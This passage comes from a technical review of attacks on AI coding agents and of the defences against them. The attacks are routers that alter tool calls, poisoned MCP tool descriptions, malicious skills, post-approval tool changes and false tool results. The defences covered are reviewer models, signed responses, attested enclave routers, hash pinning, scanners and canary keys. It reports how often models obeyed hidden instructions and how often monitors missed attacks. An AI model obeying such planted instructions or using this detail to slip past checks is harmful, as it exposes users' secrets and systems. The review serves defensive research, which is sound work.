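| Allowlist | 34.9% | 30.8–44.1% | 30–44% |
| Reviewer: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 39.8–48.3% | 21–26% |
| Reviewer: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 39.1–42.4% | 9–14% |
| Reviewer: Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3–44.4% | 41–53% |
| Reviewer: Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 50.8–51.8% | 15–20% |

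A separate reviewer is better than none, but even Qwen3.6-Plus, the most consistent of the four, let through about half of the subtler alterations.

Part of the shortfall arose because edits to existing files never triggered a review. These edits made up 49 of the 400 samples, so no reviewer could have blocked more than 88% of the altered calls. At the simplest level, DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked about 73% of the calls that could trigger a review.

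Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The allowlist applies a fixed rule to the same 400 samples at every level, so it should block the same number each time, but its block rate varied by 13 percentage points. Something other than the content of the samples must have affected the counts, and it may also have affected the reviewers' results.

The last column gives the share of blocks that were wrong, not the false-positive rate, in a test where every session contained an attack. At the simplest level, DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 745 altered calls and 74 harmless ones in 1,200 sessions. If only one session in 1,000 contained an altered call, about 99% of its blocks would be wrong. The share could be even higher, because the researchers counted harmless calls only up to the point of the attack.

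### Where the results agree and what remains untested

Liu et al. and Fu et al. both tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode and found no built-in protection in any of them. Approved lists blocked 100% of altered calls in Liu et al.'s study and 31% to 44% in Fu et al.'s, mostly because the samples differed. Liu et al. used commands that broke the gate's rules, whereas many of Fu et al.'s samples cause harm without contacting an unknown domain or installing an unknown package. The block rate for such a list therefore depends mostly on which attacks the researchers included.

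Altered code edits are the least protected case. The policy gate covers shell commands, and the reviewers never examined edits to existing files. Luo and colleagues tested several content detectors on altered code, allowing 5% false positives. The best one measured perplexity, or how improbable a text is under a language model. It caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django fixes. A policy engine caught none. Both teams conclude that providers need to make their responses verifiable, as do Liu and colleagues.

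Neither the April nor the July study measured how often people reject altered calls when they see them in a permission prompt. Both studies altered calls on their way to the agent program, but neither tested false tool results on their way back to the model. An approved list and an independent reviewer might catch different attacks, but the studies report each defence separately, so the published totals don't show how much they overlap. Fu and colleagues also didn't test attackers who knew how the reviewer worked, and it would probably block fewer of those attacks than the reported rates suggest.

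Synthetic and handwritten samples also can't show which alterations are common in practice. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) confirmed no cases of injected content in 3,332 responses from commercial routers, but four of the 20 services returned tool calls when the request had disabled them. The agent program can catch that violation without seeing the original response, by rejecting any tool call returned for a request that disabled tools.

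## Designs that verify where a tool call came from

Policy gates, anomaly screens and reviewer models evaluate a tool call by its content, so they can miss a substituted call that looks ordinary. A client could instead check whether the call is the one the model produced. This check would reject altered calls and accept unaltered ones, regardless of how plausible they look.

A cryptographic signature can verify where a tool call came from. Honest calls arrive with a valid signature and altered calls almost never do, so the total variation distance between the two groups is close to 1. If honest calls never fail the check, every alarm is correct, even when attacks are rare. The check does not detect prompt injection, because the model itself writes the harmful call and the signature is genuine.

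### A provider-signed response

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues proposed that providers sign their tool calls, much as mail servers sign email under the DKIM standard. The signature would cover five fields, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

| Signed field | Value in the npm example | What the signature prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model that answered | Passing off one model's answer as another's |
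| Tool name | Shell | Switching to a different tool |
| Arguments | `npm install lodash` | Replacing the package name |
| Finish reason | Waiting for a tool result | Misreporting whether the model had finished |
| Client nonce | A random number used once | Reusing an old signed response |

A digital signature depends on two keys. The provider signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. For the install command, the process would work like this:

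1. The agent program generates a nonce and sends it with the request.
2. The model writes the tool call. The provider puts the five fields into a standard form and computes their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes.
3. The provider signs the hash and attaches the signature to the response.
4. The agent program rebuilds the five fields from the response it received and its own nonce, and computes the hash again.
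5. It uses the provider's public key to check the signature against this hash, and runs the call only if they match.

If the router replaces `lodash` with another package name, the agent program computes a different hash in step 4 and the signature no longer matches. The router can't produce a new signature without the private key.

These five fields leave out the request. A router could therefore alter the developer's request, or a tool result inside it, and return the provider's genuine signed answer to the altered version. Luo and colleagues closed this gap in a working system called sign-c, which signs the following record:

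b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s is the session, t is the turn, q is the request and c is the list of tool calls with the finish reason. H is a hash function and κ converts a message to a standard form. The client recomputes b from the request it sent and the response it received. It also signs its requests, so the provider's side can reject an altered request before it reaches the model.

The standard form is needed because honest routers often reorder fields or change spacing, which would invalidate a signature over the exact bytes. In sign-c, κ keeps only the identifier, name and arguments of each tool call, the order of the calls, and the finish reason. The signature doesn't cover the surrounding explanation, so a router can still change what the developer reads about a call.

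A router could also delete the signature to make it look as if the provider doesn't sign. To prevent this, the client must know beforehand which providers sign and what their public keys are. This information can be included in the client's installation or come directly from the provider's website. If the router's operator also supplies the client software, the developer needs a separate way to verify that software.

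Sign-c rejected every altered code edit, 353 on the APPS programming exercises and 58 on Django. Content detectors had missed most of them. In a separate test, the system rejected none of 694 honest responses, so by the 3/n rule the false-rejection rate could be as high as about 0.4%. That limit applies only to reordered fields and changed spacing, the kinds of reformatting in the test. Luo and colleagues did not test routers that reassemble streamed answers or convert between providers' formats, and a conversion that κ does not handle could make every honest call fail.

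Signing and encryption added a median of 3 milliseconds, while the model took about 18 seconds to answer. No provider took part. The researchers ran a gateway that did the signing, and they argue that a provider would have to do the same work.

### Streamed answers and honest changes

When a provider streams an answer, some of the text arrives before a signature over the whole answer can. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, handles this with a hash chain. Leaving out some labels, the calculation is:

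chain₀ = H(request)

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁, H(pieceᵢ))

The provider signs the final value. If a router removes, adds, changes or reorders a piece, the client computes a different final value. The provider can also sign intermediate values, so the client can tell how much of an interrupted answer is genuine. An agent program that acts on a piece before checking a signature loses this protection.

Some intermediaries change messages for good reasons. A company gateway might add policy text to a request or remove personal data from an answer. In AEX, a gateway that does this signs a receipt linking the hash of the old version to the hash of the new one. The client decides which gateways to trust. The receipt identifies which gateway made the change but does not show that the change was reasonable.

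Guan also notes that an answer with a valid signature may still be wrong, and that the provider may have added a hidden prompt or used different model weights from those it advertises. The evidence for AEX so far comes from a prototype and local simulations.

### Why a secure connection is not enough

A router can alter tool calls despite encryption, and certificate pinning, which accepts only a particular certificate or key, does not prevent this. Pinning the router's certificate only keeps out impostors. If the developer pins the provider's certificate instead, the connection fails because the router cannot present that certificate as its own. Mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, does not stop the router from altering calls either.

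A signature on the call itself can also come from the wrong party. LiteLLM's *MCP Zero Trust Auth (JWT Signer)* describes a feature that signs each call a LiteLLM gateway sends to an MCP server. The server can then reject calls that bypassed the gateway and its access rules. But the gateway would also sign a call with a substituted package name, so the signature doesn't verify that the call matches what the model wrote.

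### Deployment

As of October 2026, no major provider was known to sign tool calls. In March, Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not sign its responses and that Anthropic signed extended thinking blocks but not text or tool calls. Airia sells AI security products, but Liu and colleagues also found no deployed signing of tool-call arguments by major providers or in MCP. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, revised on 2 October, still described signed responses as a feature providers had yet to ship.

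The July revision of MCP did not change this. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists stronger authorization, which controls who may use a server, among the main changes, but not response signing. In a September talk, Soria Parra, who co-created the protocol, set out priorities for the next 12 months, including long-running tasks, skills, and authentication and authorization (ITmedia, *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*).

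Client software is further along. *llm sign*, an open-source library, can check signatures on responses in OpenAI's format. It also has a mode for providers that do not sign, but a client that accepts unsigned responses in that mode is not protected against a router that deletes signatures.

### An attested router

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, which is unrelated to the firewall of the same name, for developers who want protection without waiting for providers to sign anything. AEGIS handles messages inside an enclave, a hardware-protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read or modify. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program running there by its measurement, a hash of the loaded code.

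The process has six steps:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code and build instructions, and records the release in a public log.
2. The client, perhaps with help from a coding agent, reviews the source, rebuilds the program and stores its measurement.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the developer's machine sends the enclave a nonce. The enclave returns an attestation containing its measurement, the nonce and a hash of its connection certificate.
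4. The local program checks all three values and the hardware's signature. If any check fails, it sends no request.
5. If the checks succeed, it sends the request over the encrypted connection. The enclave asks the operator's software which account to use, without revealing the request, and finds the provider's address in a list built into the enclave program.
6. The enclave forwards the request body unchanged and relays the response byte for byte. The operator's software receives token counts for billing.

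The certificate hash in step 3 ties the attestation to this connection. Without it, an operator could show the client a genuine attestation from an enclave but receive the request somewhere else. The client completes step 4 before sending the request because if it checks afterwards, it may already have exposed its secrets. AEGIS can therefore stop the operator from copying passwords, which a signature on the response cannot do. AEGIS also protects each piece of a streamed answer as it arrives.

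#### Threat model and formal analysis

The attacker in the threat model is the router's operator, who controls the host machine and its databases, carries all the network traffic and chooses the provider account. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and model are honest and that the enclave hardware works as specified.

Under these assumptions, they prove limits on what the operator can do. For altered messages, the limit is:

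P(altered message accepted) ≤ P(enclave program subverted) + P(client connection broken) + P(provider connection broken)

Each term on the right is negligible if the hardware and encryption are sound. The proof also assumes that the enclave program relays messages unchanged.

The researchers then checked the order of the protocol's steps with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. It verified all five security properties against an operator who could read, replay and inject traffic. The researchers also tested six versions with a different check removed from each, and some of the proofs failed in every case. This suggests that the model could expose a missing check.

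#### Reviewing the code

The ProVerif analysis covered a model of the protocol, so someone still has to show that the enclave program matches it. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted relay to 851 lines of code to make this review practical. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the most similar open-source enclave gateway has 10,434, though that gateway also transforms messages. These counts exclude the shared toolkit and base system that AEGIS depends on.

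To test whether coding agents could do the review, the researchers planted ten faults, each in a separate copy of the code. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. Ten faults are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for Codex's detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%, and Claude Code could miss up to about 26% of similar faults. The tests are also weak evidence about deliberate backdoors, because a dishonest operator would try to hide them from reviewers.

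The public log adds some protection because an operator cannot prepare a special version for one client without recording it where others can see it. This helps only if someone examines the recorded versions.

#### Cost

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code running outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds of the delay. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds.

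The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB request. Coding agents resend the conversation on every round, so long sessions will tend towards these higher figures. The delay is still small compared with a model call, which took about a second in the researchers' tests with real providers.

#### What AEGIS excludes

AEGIS does not protect against a dishonest provider or a model that writes a harmful call after a prompt injection. It also does not cover side-channel attacks on the hardware, which infer an enclave's secrets from physical effects or the processor's behaviour. Researchers have broken enclaves this way. AEGIS also cannot stop an operator from refusing to forward requests.

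The lengths and timing of messages remain visible, and earlier researchers reconstructed text from the sizes of encrypted pieces. Xie and colleagues note that a router operator can do this more easily than an outside eavesdropper, because the operator sees every connection and can generate training examples with its own provider accounts. The enclave could add padding to messages that the operator cannot turn off, but the prototype does not do this.

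Protection also ends at the address the enclave forwards the request to. One of the three services in the tests was OpenRouter, which is itself a router. It would receive the request in plain text and could alter the response, which AEGIS would then relay unchanged. Xie and colleagues propose that the enclave require an attestation from the next router too, but they have not built this.

### Pinned tools and packages

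A verified call can still invoke a compromised tool, so the client also needs to check that the tool is the one somebody reviewed. It can do this with hashes or signatures.

| Check | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash of a tool definition | The name, description and schema match the approved version | Whether the reviewer missed a hidden instruction; what the server's code does |
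| Pinned hash of a package | The files match the approved version | Whether that version was already malicious |
| Publisher's signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed this release | Whether the publisher is honest and still controls the key |

An agent program pins an MCP tool by hashing the tool's definition when the developer approves it. The program hashes the definition again whenever it loads the tool and blocks the tool if the hash has changed. This catches a server that adds instructions to a tool's description after approval. It also blocks every legitimate edit until someone reviews it, and pinning gives little protection if the developer approves edits without reading them.

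The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes pinning a little easier because a server's tool list is no longer allowed to vary between connections. A company can therefore compare the lists its employees receive and investigate any differences, although a malicious server could break the rule.

The hash of a tool's definition doesn't cover its code, so a remote server could keep the same description and start copying the tool's arguments to an attacker. For packages and local servers, a developer can pin the code by recording an exact version and its hash, as npm's lock files do. But if a router replaces the package name in a new install command, the project has no earlier hash to check the substitute against. Catching the change would require a list of approved packages or a signed tool call.

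*Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (2026) proposes adding signed tool manifests to MCP, together with an audit log. Signatures make updates easier because the client can accept a new version from the same publisher without a new pin. But automatic acceptance also lets through a malicious update with a valid signature, and attackers have published such updates through official accounts. A developer could require both a valid signature and a review of each new version.

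### Tamper-evident logs

Investigators need records that nobody has changed since the event. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, as in Guan's chain for streamed answers. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. The log's owner could recalculate every later hash to hide a change, so someone else needs a copy of the latest hash. The owner can provide that copy by publishing the hash in a public log.

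ArkForge's *How to Add Cryptographic Receipts to Every MCP Tool Call* describes a commercial service that issues a receipt for each tool call. The receipt contains hashes of the request and response, a timestamp from an outside authority, ArkForge's signature and a reference to an entry in a public log. The company says the signature, timestamp and log are three independent pieces of evidence, so users don't have to rely on any single party.

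That claim is too strong. The timestamp and the public log can show that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but neither outside service observed the tool call. If ArkForge recorded the wrong response, both would preserve the error, and a call that nobody recorded would not appear in the log at all.

Publishing hashes carries a small privacy risk. The same text always produces the same hash, so someone could guess a short request and check the guess against the log. Including a random nonce in the hash prevents this as long as the nonce stays secret.

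Provider signatures would make a log of an agent's traffic much more useful, because the log otherwise shows only what the router delivered. An entry with a valid signature would show what the model produced, and the chain would show that nobody had removed or edited the entry afterwards.

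## Tests of scanners for compromised tools

Pinning a tool protects the user only if the reviewer who approved it could recognise a compromised tool. Reviewers often rely on scanners for this. Four kinds of compromise leave different evidence.

| Case | Evidence it leaves | What a defender needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a tool | The code itself, and the files and connections it opens when it runs | The source code, or a record from the host |
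| Hidden instructions in a description | Text in the tool list, and later a call that the user's request doesn't explain | The full description, or the request and the call together |
| A change made after approval | A difference between the approved version and the current one | A stored copy or hash of the approved version |
| A false result from a tool that otherwise works | A well-formed answer that contradicts the facts | Another source for the same fact |

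### Malicious code

*MalTool* compares six scanners on synthetic malicious tools. Three are general products: VirusTotal, which passes a file to many antivirus programs, and Bandit and Semgrep, which search source code for risky patterns. The other three, from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup, use a language model to examine the code and descriptions of agent tools. The study also reports results for a combined scanner that flags a tool if any of the six does.

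The test set contained 1,300 standalone malicious tools (100 for each of 13 behaviours) and 5,727 real tools with malicious code added. To measure false alarms, the researchers used 1,147 repositories of real tools that they presumed harmless. VirusTotal checked only 1,300 of the modified tools because of its usage limits.

The published tables give false-negative rates, so a high rate means the scanner missed most of the malicious tools. The averages below are calculated from those tables.

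| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Modified real tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

A clean VirusTotal report is therefore almost no evidence that a new agent tool is safe. The combined scanner had the highest accuracy, 81.4%, but 86% of the tools in the test set were malicious, so a program that flagged everything would have been more accurate. If one repository in 1,000 were malicious, the combined scanner would flag about 880 harmless repositories for each malicious one it caught.

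Miss rates are lower on modified real tools partly because of false alarms. Bandit flagged 63% of harmless repositories, so it would probably have flagged many of these tools before anyone modified them. The standalone tools are a better test of whether a scanner recognises malicious code. The next table shows the share of standalone tools each scanner missed, by behaviour. It leaves out VirusTotal, which missed all of them, and Semgrep, which missed at least 88% for every behaviour.

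| What the tool does | Bandit | Tencent | Cisco | AntGroup | All six combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and session data to a remote server | 50% | 29% | 5% | 96% | 5% |
| Saves prompts and session data in a local file | 78% | 72% | 99% | 87% | 67% |
| Sends local files to a remote server | 65% | 24% | 7% | 13% | 4% |
| Searches for stored credentials | 11% | 51% | 97% | 84% | 8% |
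| Misuses stolen credentials | 15% | 34% | 1% | 49% | 0% |
| Adds false records to a database | 10% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Deletes local files | 44% | 50% | 91% | 92% | 39% |
| Deletes database records | 20% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| Downloads a malicious program | 23% | 27% | 7% | 96% | 2% |
| Takes over the processor | 8% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Takes over the graphics processor | 95% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
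| Delays its response | 16% | 72% | 100% | 96% | 16% |
| Encrypts local files | 100% | 76% | 100% | 97% | 76% |

Cisco's scanner missed at most 7% of the tools in the four categories that involve contacting a server, and at least 91% in the other nine. On the modified real tools, it missed between 14% and 52% in the same four categories. It rarely flags harmless repositories, so an alarm is worth investigating, but a clean result is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

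The scanners probably miss attacks and raise false alarms partly because legitimate tools do many of the same things. A database tool deletes records, and a tool that trains models uses the graphics processor heavily. Whether such behaviour is an attack depends on what the user wanted, which the code doesn't show. *MalTool* suggests comparing a tool's code with its description, which would at least reveal mismatches such as a weather tool that deletes records.

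Two of the researchers read 200 of the supposedly harmless tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious, which supports the false-alarm figures. The miss rates are less certain to hold in practice because all the malicious samples were synthetic.

### Hidden instructions in descriptions

A tool's poisoned description can cause harm even if the agent never calls that tool. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MCPTox* with 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. They added a poisoned tool to the list the model received, sent an ordinary request and recorded the model's tool calls. They counted an attack as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

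Across 20 model settings, 36.5% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning turned off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Turning on reasoning raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four Qwen3 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but it explicitly refused fewer than 3% of attacks.

The most successful type of attack, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed only an argument in the call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. The tool-call record then shows an expected tool with one wrong value, much like the altered arguments that Zavrak's detector mostly missed.

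Wang and colleagues counted the calls that models wrote. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) also ran the calls. They combined 18 models and 45 attack scenarios with 12 software configurations: 11 agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's API without a framework. Each run connected the agent to a legitimate MCP server and a malicious one. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's working folder and set up a server to record any attempt to send it out.

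Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. Most of these counted as successes because the agent made a tool call aimed at the secret or the recording server. The secret reached the recording server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. That figure understates the danger, because many of the other calls went to the malicious server's own tools, which in this test logged the call without sending anything.

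The attack success rate varied most by model. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable, but here the newer Anthropic models did better than the older ones. Mistral's newer model did worse, with a rate of 43.7% for Mistral Large 3 compared with 21.6% for Mistral Large 2.

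A model's results in one test may not hold in another. In *MCPTox*, 70.9% of the attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded, compared with 3.6% in the later study. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task when there was no attack, so a model that rarely called any tool would also look resistant.

Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to any check on descriptions:

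- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call.
- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to stop some scenarios.
- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as code, which seems to make the hidden instructions more effective.

The researchers read the frameworks' code and found that none of them validates a description before passing it to the model. They conclude that all the resistance came from the models, which is slightly too strong because the success rate for Llama 4 Maverick still varied by 36.5 percentage points among the nine similar configurations.

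A developer could scan tool descriptions when the agent program loads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for encoded text, unusual length and wording typical of instructions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). In the other 25 scenarios, the instruction was outside the description or was worded in a way the patterns did not cover.

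Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions with legitimate instructions for the model to use a neighbouring tool. A server usually offers several tools, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, a harmless server with 12 tools would have about a 59% chance of at least one.

A model's refusal can also alert operators to a compromised tool. Claude Opus 4.8 issued 223 refusals that cited the poisoned description, and an operator could use these to find the tool to remove. But the most susceptible models showed no sign of detecting the attack, so operators would get no alert where it would be most useful. A model that identifies an attack may also still make the harmful call, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in 4 of its 10 failures.

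The remaining options are to check the tool call against the user's request before it runs or, with access to the model's internals, to trace what caused the call, as MindGuard does.

### Instructions in skills

Scanning a skill for instructions doesn't help detect a compromise, because skills are supposed to contain instructions. A reviewer has to decide whether those instructions serve the skill's stated purpose.

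It is also hard to trace a later action to a skill, as the vendor Noma Security argued in the whitepaper that Help Net Security summarises. If an agent deletes a folder, the cause could be the skill, the user's request, a file the agent had read or a mistake by the model.

Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for risky capabilities, but the summary describes no experiment on how often investigators trace an action to the wrong cause. Noma advises auditing a skill's text before deployment and restricting what the agent can do afterwards.

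Academic researchers have tested the first half of that advice, with conflicting results. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) all evaluated Cisco's Skill Scanner.

| Test | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% (73 of 80) | 55% (33 of 60) |
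| *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 15% (10 of 65) | 0 of 13 |

The samples differ, and a positive result probably means something different in each row. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if the scanner raised at least one alert. A buyer who saw only one of these rows would badly misjudge the product.

*Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 public skills, and all five agreed that a skill was malicious in only 33 cases. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five scanners on 36 compromised skills. None flagged more than four (11.1%), and the scanners raised largely the same alerts on the clean versions of those skills.

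Truong-Le and colleagues also tested whether running a skill helps in judging it. A second agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, tried out each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. Its instructions were to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped. A system built on smaller models then judged each skill using different sets of evidence.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
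|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and pattern matches in the files | 28 | 3 |
| Content and the sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record clearly helped, but the reason is uncertain. It included the agent's account of instructions it had declined to follow, so some of the gain may come from having a stronger model read the skill. The test was also small, and its five false alarms in 60 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 18%. The researchers had not independently checked that all the skills they treated as harmless were safe.

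Another approach is to select suspicious passages and have a model judge only those. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, this method found 109 of 131 confirmed malicious skills, while a model that read the full text found 81. The overlap between the two methods implies that at least one of them flagged each of the 131 skills. The total therefore excludes any malicious skills that both missed, so the true recall of each method could be much lower.

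### Changes after approval

Even a perfect scan describes a tool only as it was at the time of the scan. Security researchers call a malicious change to an approved tool a rug pull. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, a server can do this by replacing its description, changing the code behind the same description, redirecting calls to another address or starting to use a compromised package. It can also make a series of changes, each too small to cause an alarm.

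*ETDI* (2025) explains why an ordinary client doesn't notice when a tool's definition changes. The user approves the tool once, often by name, and the client doesn't check at each later call that the full definition still matches the approved one. Shaikh and Montaruli also found that none of their 12 configurations compares a server's descriptions over time. They reported this to the maintainers of MCP's development kit, who rejected the report and replied that the host application should review tool calls.

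Hash pinning detects a changed tool description but not changed code on a remote server, where the tool's behaviour may be the first evidence of an attack. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *MCPXKIT* that such an attack also evades code review, because the malicious part arrives after the review.

Repeated scans shorten the time a compromised tool goes undetected but do not eliminate it. If a company rescans every server once a week, a change made at a random moment goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average, even if each scan catches every change.

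*Trust No Tool* (2026) studies malicious tools that can cause harm without being changed. They give plausible answers while the agent is exploring and cause harm only later, under particular conditions. The test set has 1,970 episodes of this behaviour, each with a matching safe version. A reviewer who tries such a tool a few times would see only the harmless behaviour. The paper therefore proposes judging the agent's final action in light of the whole session.

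Most proposed defences have not been directly tested. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and found 660 cases where a source linked a defence to a particular attack. The defence had been assessed against that attack in only 278 of those cases.

### False results

A tool can also run normally and return a false answer. Suppose a coding agent must query a company's safety checker about each package before installing it. The checker returns a single field, `safe`, which is `true` or `false`. An attacker who controls the checker makes it return `true` every time.

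| Package | Honest checker | Compromised checker | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | `true` | `true` | Harmless |
| Malicious | `false` | `true` | Malicious |

The false answer about the malicious package has the right format and comes from the right tool. If the checker signs its results, the signature is valid too. The agent then installs the package because the company's procedure allows it, so the next call also looks normal.

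The answer alone gives a monitor little evidence that a checker is compromised. If 1% of the packages are malicious, an uncompromised checker returns `true` 99% of the time and the compromised one returns it 100% of the time. The total variation distance between these two output distributions is 0.01, so no detector that sees one answer can have a recall more than one percentage point above its false-positive rate.

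An operator can test a checker by collecting many answers, but only with independent knowledge of how common malicious packages are. If about 1% of packages are malicious, an uncompromised checker would return `false` at least once in 300 checks with a probability of about 95%, so 300 answers of `true` in a row would be suspicious. The operator can also send the checker a package already known to be malicious, which likewise requires an independent source for the fact that the tool reports.

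The second source must be independent, because another checker that reads the same corrupted database will repeat the error. If two independent sources disagree, the operator knows that one is wrong but still has to find out which.

Models often accept false results from tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models corrupted results from a web search, a code executor and a second language model acting as an assistant. For each tool, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time on average, and for web search the rate was 68.0%. They often did so even when they had answered correctly without the tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that kept receiving misleading results could do worse than agents that received none.

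Agents that received corrupted results often made more tool calls than usual, and some questioned the result in their reasoning or stated the correct answer. A monitor could use these as weak signals, although agents also make extra calls when a task is hard. Zavrak's detector caught about 82% of sessions in which only the tool responses had changed, but such a detector has almost no text to analyze when a tool returns only `true`.

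When prompted to verify results, the models adopted false ones less often for all three tools. Such a prompt should help most when the model can get the answer without the tool. Its training data doesn't cover a package published yesterday, so the agent program would have to give it a second source to consult.

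## Field measurements with planted credentials and decoy services

In most of the tests described so far, researchers supplied the attacks themselves, so the results can't show how often attackers interfere with agents in practice. Other researchers have observed real attackers by planting keys where a thief might find them, or by setting up fake services and recording who connected. They can observe only the attackers who use a planted key or connect to a fake service.

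### What a canary credential can prove

A common type of canary credential, or planted key, imitates a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Thinkst, a company that makes such keys, reports in *A "Safety Net" for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) that any attempt to use one reveals the caller's network address, the AWS function they tried and some details of their software. The keys have no permissions, so a thief can do nothing with them.

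To test a router, a defender can put a new key in a request, send it through that router and nowhere else, and wait. If anyone uses the key, somebody on that route copied it.

An unused key is harder to interpret, because some thieves never try the keys they copy. In a hypothetical example, 10% of routers copy keys, and for half of those routers, someone tries the copied key during the test. A router whose key stays unused still has about a 5% chance of being one that copies keys. If someone tries the key for only one in ten of the copying routers, that chance is about 9%, only slightly below the 10% before the test.

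Results from planted credentials have varied widely. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes reports on internet attacks, left AWS canary keys in a shop's website code and in a public GitHub project. Attackers used all of them, but the key on the website went unused for three days, so a two-day test would not have detected its use.

At the other extreme, Vaidya, Burger and colleagues sent bank logins and password reset links over unencrypted connections around the world for a little over a year and found no case in which an eavesdropper acted on them (*Where art thou, Eve?*). They warn that encryption is still necessary, since an eavesdropper could have read everything and done nothing that the researchers could see.

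### The router survey

For the field part of *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops hosted by Shopify. They collected another 400 free routers from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes four stages of testing:

1. The researchers opened an account with the router and obtained a key for it.
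2. They connected a coding agent in a sandbox and gave it a random selection of tasks that normally involve shell commands, package installs and changes to files.
3. They executed every tool call that came back, while the sandbox recorded network connections, file changes and new processes.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious cases and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

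Liu and colleagues counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled. Every router could read the planted AWS keys, so on the key test they counted a router only if someone later used a key that had passed through it.

| Result | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router put malicious code into a tool call | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
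| Somebody used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 (4.3%) |
| Somebody emptied a planted Ethereum account | 0 | 1 (0.3%) |

The Ethereum key controlled a small amount of real cryptocurrency, and the researchers lost less than $50 in the theft. Two of the eight free routers that altered tool calls did so only under certain conditions.

The table does not show whether paid routers are safer or more dangerous than free ones. If the routers were a random sample, the 95% interval for the tampering rate would run from about 0.1% to 18% for paid routers and from 0.9% to 3.9% for free ones. The absence of stolen AWS keys among the paid routers is also weak evidence that they are safer. If such thefts were as common among paid routers as among free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain none about 30% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that paying for a router provides a more stable service but does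 not prove that its tool calls are intact.

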